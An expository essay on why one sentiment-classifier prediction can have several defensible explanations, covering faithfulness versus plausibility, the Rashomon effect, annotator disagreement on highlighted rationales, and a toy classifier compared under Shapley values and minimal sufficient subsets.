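# Ambiguous text and the problem of several reasonable explanations for one prediction

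## What it means for one prediction to have several reasonable explanations

Sentiment classifiers decide whether a piece of text expresses a favorable or an unfavorable opinion. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled examples, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside such a network why it called a given review positive. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain single predictions, partly to check that a classifier relies on the words it should. But a careful person would often accept more than one explanation for the same prediction, which complicates this check.

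Take an invented film review:

> The plot drags, but the acting is superb, the score is gorgeous, and I would happily watch it again.

Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive, and few readers would object. One reader could cite "acting is superb" as the reason, another "score is gorgeous," and another "happily watch it again." Any one of these phrases would justify the label without the other two, and none has a better claim to be *the* reason.

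Explanations come in several forms. A rationale is a subset of the words of an input, offered as the reason for its label, so each of the three phrases above is a rationale. People mark some rationales by hand, and models extract others. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to pick out short, coherent pieces of a text that suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature attribution gives every token a number for its importance to the prediction. For the film review it might give "superb" +0.4, "gorgeous" +0.3 and "drags" −0.3 (invented numbers). Software usually displays these scores as a heat-map over the text. A free-text explanation consists of sentences written by a person or a language model, such as "The reviewer finds the plot slow but loves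 the acting and the music." Any method that produces an explanation of a trained model's prediction is an explainer.

Converting one form of explanation into another loses information. *LiTEx* (2025) is a taxonomy of the reasons people give in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. In one of its examples, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top." One reasoned that people don't typically wear the two together, the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Someone comparing only the highlights would count these as one explanation.

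Explanation multiplicity is the existence of several different explanations for one prediction, each defensible on its own. This broad sense includes two narrower uses of the term. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use it only for differences between repeated runs of the same procedure, while Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, apply it to conflicts between the explanations of equally good models.

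### Three kinds of ambiguity

Sometimes the label itself is open to debate. If the film review said only "The plot drags, but the acting is superb," some readers would call it positive and others negative, and neither group would have misread it. This real disagreement among human readers about the right label is called label variation, as opposed to annotation error. When two explanations of such a text differ, they may cite different words because they explain different labels.

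The full review is ambiguous in another way. Its label is clear, but it contains several cues that are each enough to support that label. *LiTEx* uses the term "within-label variation" for cases where annotators agree on a label but give different reasons for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it overdetermination when several mechanisms inside a network are each sufficient to produce the same behavior. Redundant cues in the text do not guarantee redundant mechanisms in the model. The review gives a reader three good reasons for its label, but the classifier may use only one of them. An explanation that cites either of the others would then be wrong about the classifier, even if it is a sensible comment on the review.

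*The Dead Salmons* also distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which the collected data fit several incompatible explanations equally well. More targeted interventions on the network can help sort out the redundant mechanisms behind overdetermination. To address underspecification, the analyst needs to narrow the class of admissible explanations, for instance by requiring them to be as small as possible.

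There are also texts whose label and cue are both perfectly clear, and where the explanation still depends on what one takes "explanation" to mean. "The film is not bad" is mildly positive, and everyone can see that "not bad" is what makes it so. Now try to give "bad" a score. If the score is the amount by which the model's confidence in "positive" falls when someone deletes the word, "bad" should come out positive, because "The film is not" expresses no opinion at all. If the score is the effect of the word by itself, "bad" comes out negative. Neither calculation contains a mistake. (Shapley values, a popular compromise, average a token's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the tokens.)

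Rationales have the same problem, because "sufficient" has more than one meaning. For Lei and colleagues, words are sufficient if they can stand in for the whole text when the rest is removed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a set of features is a local sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same whatever values the remaining features take. "Acting is superb" probably suffices for a positive label under the first definition but almost certainly not under the second, since the other sixteen word positions could be filled with strongly negative words. Lei and colleagues conceded that what counts as a rationale "may be ambiguous in some contexts," and they chose test domains that keep the ambiguity small. One was beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as look and smell, because a high rating for look has far fewer reasonable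 explanations than a favorable opinion of the beer as a whole.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

So far, "reasonable" has covered two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

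Suppose that the classifier's training data included many soundtrack reviews, nearly all of them favorable, and that the classifier learned to treat the word "score" as a sign of approval and to ignore nearly everything else. It labels the film review positive. An explanation that highlights "superb" would look excellent but be false, because the faithful explanation is the absurd-looking one that highlights "score." Since the label is correct, the prediction doesn't reveal the problem, which will stay hidden until the classifier is given a review that begins "The score is dreadful." Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, make the same point with a weather system that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry, and whose designer badly needs to know if it really works that way.

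Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments of quality have no place in a test of faithfulness. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's process, and if they already understood the process, they wouldn't need the explanation. Even if an explanation helps users perform better, that is little evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heat-maps, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though every heat-map misdescribed the model.

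They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must lose something, which makes it easy to find a counterexample to any method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. This seems right, but several explanations of one prediction could still be about equally faithful while omitting different things.

### Equally good models

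Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. They describe the assumption without defending it, and there is a long-standing reason to doubt it.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this reason the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman (2001) describes the effect as a class of models containing many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error rate. His example is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 available variables, which allows about 140,000 choices. He writes out three equations whose errors could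 all be within one percent of each other. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Each equation, fitted alone, would give a clear but different idea of which variables matter.

The set of all models that perform a task about equally well is the Rashomon set. Ganesh and colleagues define it through a tolerance. If accuracy on a dataset $D$ is the only measure of performance, models $h_1$ and $h_2$ belong to the same Rashomon set when

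$$|\mathrm{Acc}(h_1, D) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_2, D)| \le \epsilon,$$

and they exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than some chosen threshold in another respect, such as the importance they give to each token. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than identical predictions, since two classifiers can make the same number of errors on different reviews. Still, both may call the film review positive, one because of "superb" and the other because of "gorgeous." An explainer that reported this difference would be doing its job.

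It is debatable how much the effect applies to language. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes it to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that no model can predict, and counts language processing among the non-noisy problems, where the effect may be weaker. Sentiment doesn't fit that category well, because readers disagree about some of the labels. The effect could also arise from redundancy. If favorable reviews nearly always contain several favorable words, a classifier can ignore half of that vocabulary and lose almost no accuracy, and different classifiers can ignore different halves.

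### When an explanation is evidence

Reasonableness is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true of the model. An explanation is evidence that the model used a reason only if the explanation would probably have looked different had the model not used it. For example, an explainer that highlights "superb" in every review containing the word, whatever the classifier does with it, provides no evidence about the classifier.

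The idea is a special case of what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the severity requirement. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data count as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies a similar requirement to language models said to explain people's choices. A system could predict a choice first and then compose a plausible rationale for it, so plausibility can't distinguish such a system from one that has found the real cause.

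A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true, and under the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out, it measures how strongly the observation favors the one over the other. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Explainer A highlights "superb" 90 percent of the time when a classifier relies on that word, and 60 percent of the time when the classifier relies on other words instead. Explainer B also manages 90 percent in the former case, but only 10 percent in the latter. For an explanation that highlights "superb," the ratios are

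$$\text{A: } \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9.$$

Someone who starts with even odds that the classifier relies on "superb" should be 60 percent confident after seeing A's heat-map and 90 percent confident after seeing B's, even if the two heat-maps are identical. The confidence levels differ because of what each explainer would have shown for a classifier that worked another way. The heat-map alone can't reveal this, so one has to test the explainer on models whose workings are known or deliberately altered. *The Dead Salmons*, for instance, recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomized weights.

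The ratio also depends on which rival A is compared with. If the rival hypothesis is that the explainer highlights one of the review's 19 words at random, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 1/19, or about 17. This counts strongly against chance but does little to rule out a classifier that relies on "gorgeous." Mayo's warning about non-exhaustive alternatives applies here, because a hypothesis can easily beat one weak rival and still be badly tested.

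Mayo also objects that likelihood ratios, as testers commonly use them, do not account for how an analyst selected a result. This matters when a prediction has several reasonable explanations, because the analyst can choose which to report. Suppose an analyst runs five explainers, each as good as B and with independent errors, and reports any heat-map that highlights "superb." If the classifier does not rely on the word, the chance that at least one explainer highlights it anyway is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 percent. If the classifier does rely on it, at least one explainer is nearly certain to highlight it. For a reader who is told only that an explainer highlighted the word, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.4.

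The test concerns changes in the explanation, not in the label. If we delete "superb" from the film review, the classifier will probably still label it positive because two other cues remain, but that doesn't show that "superb" played no part in the original prediction. More than one explanation can also pass the test. If a classifier uses both "superb" and "gorgeous," two explanations that each cite one of the words can both pass, and they conflict only if each is presented as complete.

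Hwang and colleagues sort disagreements between explanations by what varies and what stays fixed. Sorted like that, multiplicity has at least six sources, any of which can operate while the label stays the same:

- People who agree on a label can mark different words as the reason for it.
- A classifier simple enough to understand completely can have different correct explanations under different definitions of "explanation."
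- Different explainers can rank the words of one text differently for one trained classifier.
- Analysts who look inside a single network can arrive at rival accounts, depending on which internal part they inspect.
- Retraining on the same data from a different random starting point can produce an equally accurate classifier that relies on other words.
- A language model that explains its own answers can give a different reason when someone rewords the question.

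## Readers who agree on the sentiment and highlight different words

People can agree that a film review is positive and still point to different words as the reason. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, measured how much such readers differ. They recruited 332 people online and showed them the same ten IMDb reviews. Participants labeled each review positive or negative, and all but one comparison group then marked the words that supported the label. Two of the reviews were strongly positive, two were strongly negative, two were long, two were short, and two mostly summarized the film instead of judging it.

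The researchers varied the task in three phases, with new participants each time, to test how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. The first phase compared six sets of instructions. In the simplest, participants had to highlight the most important words and phrases that suggested the label. In another, these also had to suggest the same label if they appeared in other reviews. Two set a target of 10 to 20 percent of the words, and one of those included a running counter on the screen. The last two came from earlier research. In one, participants had to highlight what would tell someone to see or avoid the film, and in the other, *all* the words that suggested the label.

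In the second phase, some participants gave two-sided rationales, marking the words that supported their label and then the words against it. Through that phase, people could mark a phrase by dragging the mouse across it. In the third phase, some had to click each word separately, and the researchers asked some of these people for "words" instead of "words and phrases."

### How much the readers agreed

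Readers leave most words of a review unmarked, so any two of them will treat most words alike even if they have nothing in common. Sullivan and colleagues therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of judgments about the same word that differ. $D_e$ is the share that would differ if one drew the pairs at random from all the judgments, regardless of word. Alpha is 1 when readers agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

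Take the invented film review from the previous section, which has 19 words. Suppose one reader marks "superb" and "gorgeous," and another marks "superb," "happily" and "again." They treat 16 of the 19 words alike, which sounds like a respectable 84 percent. But $D_o$ is 3/19, or about 0.158, and their 38 judgments consist of 5 marks and 33 blanks, so

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 5 \times 33}{38 \times 37} \approx 0.235 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.158}{0.235} \approx 0.33.$$

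These two readers avoided only about a third of the disagreement that chance would have produced.

People in the experiment barely disagreed about the labels. Alpha was 1.0 for six of the ten reviews in every condition, and at least 0.8 for the other four, which were the long and the ambiguous ones. They agreed far less on the words. Average alpha was between 0.28 and 0.35 in the conditions of the first two phases where people marked words only for their own label, roughly the level of the two readers above. It tended to be higher for short reviews than for long or ambiguous ones. People agreed even less on which words were evidence against their label, with averages of 0.19 to 0.26.

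Readers did agree on some words. One short review begins "This has to be the worst movie I have seen" and later calls the film "so bad." Nearly everyone marked "worst" and "bad," whatever their instructions, but only some people marked the many other highlighted words.

Readers disagreed partly about how many words to mark. The median participant marked between 8.7 and 13.4 percent of the words, depending on the instructions, and these differences were not significant. Individuals differed much more. Within a single instruction group, a quarter of participants marked under 8.8 percent of the words and another quarter marked over 18.2 percent. If two readers ranked the words of a 100-word review in the same order of importance, but one marked the top 9 and the other the top 18, their alpha would be 0.62. Different stopping points can therefore explain a good part of the gap between an alpha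 of 1 and one of 0.3, but probably not all of it, because readers also prefer different words.

The software affected how much people marked more than the instructions did. The median participant marked 14.2 percent of the words when people could drag, 5.7 percent when they had to click, and 4.5 percent when they had to click and the researchers asked only for "words." Half of the people who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen," compared with one in 18 of those asked only for "words." Clicking did not by itself make people agree more, though. Alpha was 0.29 among people who clicked on "words and phrases" and 0.38, the highest average of any condition, among those who clicked on "words." Agreement seems to improve when people no longer have to decide how much context to include, but their rationales then contain less of it.

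Crowds were far more predictable than individuals in which words they marked. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people in each group marked each word, and correlated these counts between the six instruction sets. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95 with 18 people per group, but averaged between 0.56 and 0.65 with three people drawn at random from each group. A dataset with three annotators per text will therefore partly reflect who happened to take part.

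Agreement can be much higher. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for rationales on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. Three words are usually enough for a rationale in this dataset, and many of them are as blunt as "excellent" or "terrible." But the two annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already proposed, and high agreement that a rationale is acceptable doesn't rule out other acceptable ones. Two people can both accept "superb" as a good reason even if, choosing for themselves, one would have marked "gorgeous" and the other "happily."

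### What divides readers

Judging from the ten reviews, length and plot summary seem to cause trouble. Long reviews are more likely to mix praise with criticism. In the two-sided groups, even after settling on a label, the median participant marked 3.5 to 4.8 percent of the words as evidence for the opposite one. Plot summary leaves readers with little to mark. One of the ambiguous reviews retells the story of a giant praying mantis that heads for New York, and its only opinions are that the effects look crude today and that the film was memorable for a boy of ten in 1957.

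Readers also highlight different words in indirect statements. The short negative review ends by saying that one would watch the film only if every other film on earth, and television, "had been destroyed." A few people in each group marked most of that sentence, but most of those who had to click marked only "destroyed," which doesn't describe the film on its own. In a positive review, the writer declines to reveal the plot and promises that the reader will be "glad." About half of the participants in the first phase marked that word, although it doesn't describe the film either.

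When a review contains negation, readers can use the same word as evidence for either label. Some people marked "not very interesting" as a reason for a negative label and "interesting" as a reason for a positive one. The same happened with "happy ending" in a review that praised a film for not having one. In two of the two-sided groups, 72 and 78 percent of participants used at least one word for both labels somewhere in the ten reviews. This is the "not bad" problem from the previous section, but here it arose among ordinary readers, without a defined score.

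Sarcasm can leave readers unsure whether a text expresses an opinion at all. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, describe a tweet mocking a 15-year-old who owns a powerful new phone and will presumably use it for Facebook and Snapchat. Two of five annotators called the tweet negative, and three found no sentiment. Rhetorical questions can also divide readers. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found many of them among the tweets that annotators disagreed about most when labeling offensive language.

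These are plausible causes, but ten reviews are too few to show how much each contributes. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), attempts to predict disagreement from the text in related tasks have had mixed results that depend on the dataset. In *CEI* (2026), a benchmark about what people mean by indirect remarks, the length of a remark had almost no correlation with agreement about it, so length alone probably didn't make the long reviews difficult.

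### When the label is in dispute as well

Sullivan and colleagues could study reasons almost in isolation because their participants agreed so well on the labels. With other texts, variation in the labels makes this harder. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues collected five labels for each of 7,026 tweets. All five annotators agreed on 34 percent of the tweets, four agreed on 30 percent, and three on 28 percent. On the remaining 8 percent, no label got more than two votes. Builders of sentiment datasets had often discarded such tweets, sometimes more than 30 percent of their annotated data. But a classifier in use receives tweets with no advance indication of which ones its designers would have discarded.

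Kenyon-Dean and colleagues proposed a "complicated" class for these texts. Their annotators could use it but rarely did. Only 62 tweets got a majority for "complicated," and only one got all five votes (its author found the iPhone 6s big and hard to use but still liked it). People can disagree about a text without finding it ambiguous, because each may think the label is obvious.

A more recent approach detects mixed texts without asking anyone to label them as mixed. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) examined the common practice of using a fixed table to convert emotion labels into sentiment, with joy counted as positive and anger as negative. This works well unless a tweet expresses both. Among tweets with a clearly positive or negative label, those with opposed emotions made up only 9 percent of tweets but 55 percent of the cases where a model working from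 the emotion labels got the sentiment backward. Öhman and Mohammad recommend keeping a mixed class or giving no label when the emotions conflict.

In their other experiment, participants judged whether a word was positive, negative, both or neither, first on its own and then inside a sentence. The researchers picked words whose meaning seemed likely to shift, along with control words they expected to stay the same. Context changed the judgment in 57 percent of cases for the first group and 20 percent for the controls. Because of how the words were chosen, the 57 percent doesn't apply to vocabulary in general, but it shows how much a rationale can lose when it consists of single highlighted words taken out of their sentences.

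Readers who choose different labels are likely to cite different words, so only a comparison of readers who chose the same label can show whether their reasons differ.

### The same highlights for different reasons

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe made this comparison for pairs of sentences in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023). Their 48 annotators judged whether a statement was true, false or undetermined given a context, highlighted the relevant words, and explained their choice in writing. The dataset contains 122 pairs, each with at least ten responses. Unlike in many earlier datasets, the people who chose the labels also wrote the explanations.

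Average alpha for the highlights was 0.22. It rose only to between 0.25 and 0.31 among annotators who had chosen the same label, which is about the level Sullivan and colleagues found for film reviews. Jiang and colleagues suspect that their software added some noise because it allowed dragging. The film-review experiment supports this only weakly, because agreement in that experiment rose when people marked "words", and clicking alone did not raise it.

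People can highlight the same words for different reasons, as the two annotators who marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" did, and they may not even agree on the label. In one item, the context mentions a metaphor devised by a master manipulator, and the statement is "The simile was created by the manipulator." Three annotators highlighted the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile," but gave three different labels. One thought that all metaphors are similes, so the statement must be true. Another thought that they are different figures of speech, so it must be false. The third agreed that they are different but pointed out that the manipulator could have created a simile too.

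Annotators who chose the same label also gave different reasons in their written explanations. In another item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the statement is "I'm so sick of summer." Some annotators judged the statement false because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another judged it false because a person who hates dead plants probably loves summer.

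Jiang and colleagues found such differences in 16 of the 122 items, but the number depends on how finely one sorts the reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the same explanations into the eight categories of the *LiTEx* taxonomy. Six concern the text itself, such as what its words mean or what it leaves out, and two concern knowledge about the world. When all four of the annotators they tracked chose the same label, pairs of them used the same category only 62 percent of the time. In VariErr, a similar dataset with four annotators, the figure was 76 percent. People who gave the same kind of reason, however, usually agreed on the label.

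The four annotators also differed in how often they relied on inferences from world knowledge. One did so in 54 percent of explanations, while two others did so in 20 and 16 percent.

A person's reason for a label can change even when the label doesn't. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) had the same five annotators judge a statement first against a written caption and later against the photograph it described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations, all from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of the pairs, the annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason for it.

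### Is it only carelessness?

Marking words is tedious, many of the annotators did it online for money, and some surely clicked without much thought. If carelessness were the main cause of the low agreement, the disagreement would be evidence about their working conditions, not about explanations.

Random clicking doesn't fit the film-review data. Participants read the reviews well enough to agree on nearly every label, and separate groups of 18 people produced almost the same counts for each word. But the counts would also be similar if everyone had the same opinion of every word and chose somewhat arbitrarily among the less important ones. Researchers would need to observe the same people more than once to tell lasting differences between readers from momentary whims.

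*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) collected sentiment labels for over 1.6 million tweets. About 15 percent were labeled twice, sometimes by the same annotator and sometimes by two different ones. Annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset except one about emojis. If disagreement came only from random slips, and everyone was equally prone to them, annotators would have disagreed with themselves as often as with each other.

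Some of the evidence against carelessness is weaker. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues trained a classifier on their tweets, and it scored 0.80 on tweets with unanimous labels but 0.53 on tweets with a bare majority (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). They concluded that the tweets themselves differ and that disagreement is not simply human error. But careless annotators would also leave more wrong labels on the low-agreement tweets, and the classifier would score lower for disagreeing with those labels. Riedler and colleagues report that annotators remained fairly confident on items where they split three to two, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 5.4 on unanimous items. This suggests that they held competing interpretations in good faith, although careless annotators could also report high confidence.

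The content of the explanations is more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues included 12 items on which earlier annotators had all agreed, to catch people who weren't paying attention. New annotators disagreed on these too, and gave legitimate reasons. For one item, they had to judge whether thousands of people come to see some wax models, given only that the models are on display in a museum. Most found this undetermined, but others argued that museums generally attract crowds. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) describes a more systematic check used in VariErr. After writing their explanations, the annotators independently judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Explanations that fail this check can count as errors, and those that pass are evidence of real variation.

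Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether the differences between VariErr's four annotators are stable. They removed as much of each item's content as they could, then trained a program to tell which annotator had written an explanation. It was right 57 percent of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96 percent of the time from the average of 50 explanations by one person. When they shuffled the annotators' names within each item, the differences in style were much smaller, so chance is not a good explanation for the original differences.

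This shows that the annotators differ consistently, but it's less clear how they differ. Chen and colleagues measured features such as explanation length and use of the first person, which may reflect writing habits more than reasoning. An annotator who consistently put in little effort would also be easy to recognize. Hong and colleagues' categories come closer to reasoning and also show differences between individuals. But with only four annotators from each dataset, we can't tell from either result how common such profiles are.

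Carelessness and real variation can occur in the same dataset, and sometimes one can separate them. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which fits a style of political talk that criticizes indirectly. In the later batches, confusion rose between all pairs of labels at once, as one would expect if the annotators had become careless. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not treat observed variation as wholly signal or wholly noise, and this seems right for rationales too. An alpha of 0.3 surely reflects some sloppy marking, but removing it would not leave one correct set of words.

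### Scoring a model against one gold rationale

Researchers often evaluate a model's explanation by comparing it with a "gold" rationale, a set of words marked by people and treated as the correct answer. When several people have annotated a text, the gold rationale usually contains the words that a majority marked. Sullivan and colleagues think their results call this practice into question.

The two readers of the invented review show why. If the gold rationale is "superb" and "gorgeous," the second reader's choice of "superb," "happily" and "again" matches it on one word. That gives a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. The usual overlap score, F1, is their harmonic mean, which is 0.4 out of 1. A careful reader would get this score, so a model that gets it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. We should know how well people score against each other before calling a model's score low.

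The score also depends on who wrote the gold rationale. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected rationales for sentiment and common-sense questions from six groups of annotators defined by age and ethnicity, and compared the rationales where the groups agreed on the label. The groups differed systematically in the words they marked. Explanations from 16 language models tended to match the rationales of older and white annotators best. The same model could therefore score higher or lower on a benchmark that used annotators from only one of these groups.

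One remedy is to keep the disagreement in the data. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, work with hate speech, where readers disagree about the label as well as the words. In their English dataset, alpha is 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales. They replace the majority's yes-or-no decision on each word with a "soft" rationale, which weights each word's importance using all the annotators' marks. Models trained on these soft rationales, or on every word that any annotator had marked, generally did better on measures of agreement with people. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also favours combining the marks of several annotators, because one person may mark too few words. Collecting these rationales takes time. Participants in the film-review experiment took about two and a half times as long to give a label and a rationale as to give a label alone.

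Better gold rationales make a plausibility test fairer, but the test still doesn't measure faithfulness. An explainer that always highlighted the words most readers highlight would get a perfect mark even if the classifier had learned to rely on the word "score."

Explanations that match human annotations better can score worse on faithfulness. A common test of faithfulness is comprehensiveness, which is how much a model's confidence in its label falls after deleting the highlighted words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that score single tokens with explanations that link whole phrases. The linked phrases matched human annotations better but did worse on comprehensiveness, while the single tokens often matched the annotations less well than a random baseline. But low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that an explanation is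 unfaithful, because redundant cues left in the text can keep the model's confidence high.

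## A four-line sentiment classifier with two correct explanations

Someone who sees two readers highlight different words can suspect carelessness. Someone who sees two different explanations of a neural network can suspect that one of them misdescribes it, since nobody knows exactly how the network works. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, removed both suspicions by writing a sentiment classifier that anyone can understand completely:

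```
if the review contains "very good":      score = 0.9
otherwise, if it contains "nice":        score = 0.7
otherwise, if it contains "good":        score = 0.6
otherwise:                               score = 0
```

Sentiment scores run from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and a difference of 0.1 counts as a different sentiment. The classifier returns 0.7 for "The movie was good, it was actually nice."

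One explanation for that score is "nice" alone, because "good" would matter only for a score of 0.6. Another also gives "good" some credit, because without "nice" the classifier would return 0.6 if "good" were present and 0 if it weren't. Camburu and colleagues accept both explanations as correct and show that two popular families of explainers are each designed to find a different one.

### Sharing out the score

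Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are words and the gain is the score. If $N$ is the set of words in the review, and $m(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ remain, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)\bigr].$$

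The bracket is the change in the score when word $i$ is added to the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change in the score from adding word $i$, taken over every order of adding the words one at a time.

Only two words matter in the first sentence. If "good" arrives first, it brings 0.6 and "nice" then adds 0.1. If "nice" arrives first, it brings 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. Therefore

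$$\phi_{\text{nice}} = \frac{0.1 + 0.7}{2} = 0.4 \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = \frac{0.6 + 0}{2} = 0.3.$$

The other example is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good," which scores 0.9. Three words matter, so there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | "nice" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
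| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.417 |

"Nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very," even though the classifier returned 0.9 because it found "very good."

Shapley values are popular partly because of a uniqueness theorem. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) consider explanations that give each feature a score and add up the scores. They show that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores plus a baseline equal the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The theorem assumes that every subset of words has one fixed value, and *llmSHAP* (2025) points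 out that some of the guarantees can fail for language models, whose outputs usually involve random sampling.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) surveys other options for someone who doesn't insist on these properties. The leave-one-out score is the drop in the classifier's output when one deletes a word from the full text. For the "very good" sentence, it gives 0.2 each to "very" and "good" and nothing to "nice." The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally and gives 0.425 to "good," 0.375 to "nice" and 0.125 to "very." These add up to 0.925, slightly more than the total to be shared out. The scores also depend on the choice of units. If we treat "very good" as a single unit, its Shapley value is 0.55, and that of "nice" is 0.35. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across such groupings, because each grouping defines a different game.

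### Words that are enough

A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that yields the same prediction on its own, and from which one can remove nothing without changing it. In symbols, $S$ is a minimal sufficient subset of the text $x$ if

$$m(S) = m(x) \quad \text{and} \quad m(S') \neq m(x) \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S.$$

For the first sentence, this gives {"nice"}. For the other, it gives {"very", "good"}, and "nice" doesn't appear at all.

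The two explanations describe different things. A Shapley value measures how much a word adds to the score, on average, over all the ways of building up the review. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that would have produced this score without the others. So "nice" can be important on average and unnecessary in this particular review without contradiction.

Even the question about sufficiency is incomplete until someone specifies what has to stay the same. It could be the exact score, or only the label "positive." Here are the minimal sufficient subsets under three versions of the question:

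| What must stay the same | "…good, it was actually nice" | "…nice, in fact, it was very good" |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | {nice} | {very, good} |
| A score of at least 0.65 | {nice} | {nice} and {very, good} |
| A score of at least 0.5 | {nice} and {good} | {nice} and {good} |

If everything from 0.5 upward counts as positive, "very" plays no part in explaining the label, although it is essential to explaining the score.

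*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects Shapley values as "fundamentally flawed" for explanation, partly because they can give credit to irrelevant features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as irrelevant if it is in no minimal set that suffices for the prediction. "Good" is irrelevant in the first sentence by this definition, because the classifier returns 0.7 with or without a plain "good" as long as "nice" is present and "very good" is absent. Yet the Shapley value of "good" is 0.3. The objection is right for someone who wants to know what the 0.7 depended on, but a zero for "good" would mislead someone who wants to know what else in the review the classifier would respond to.

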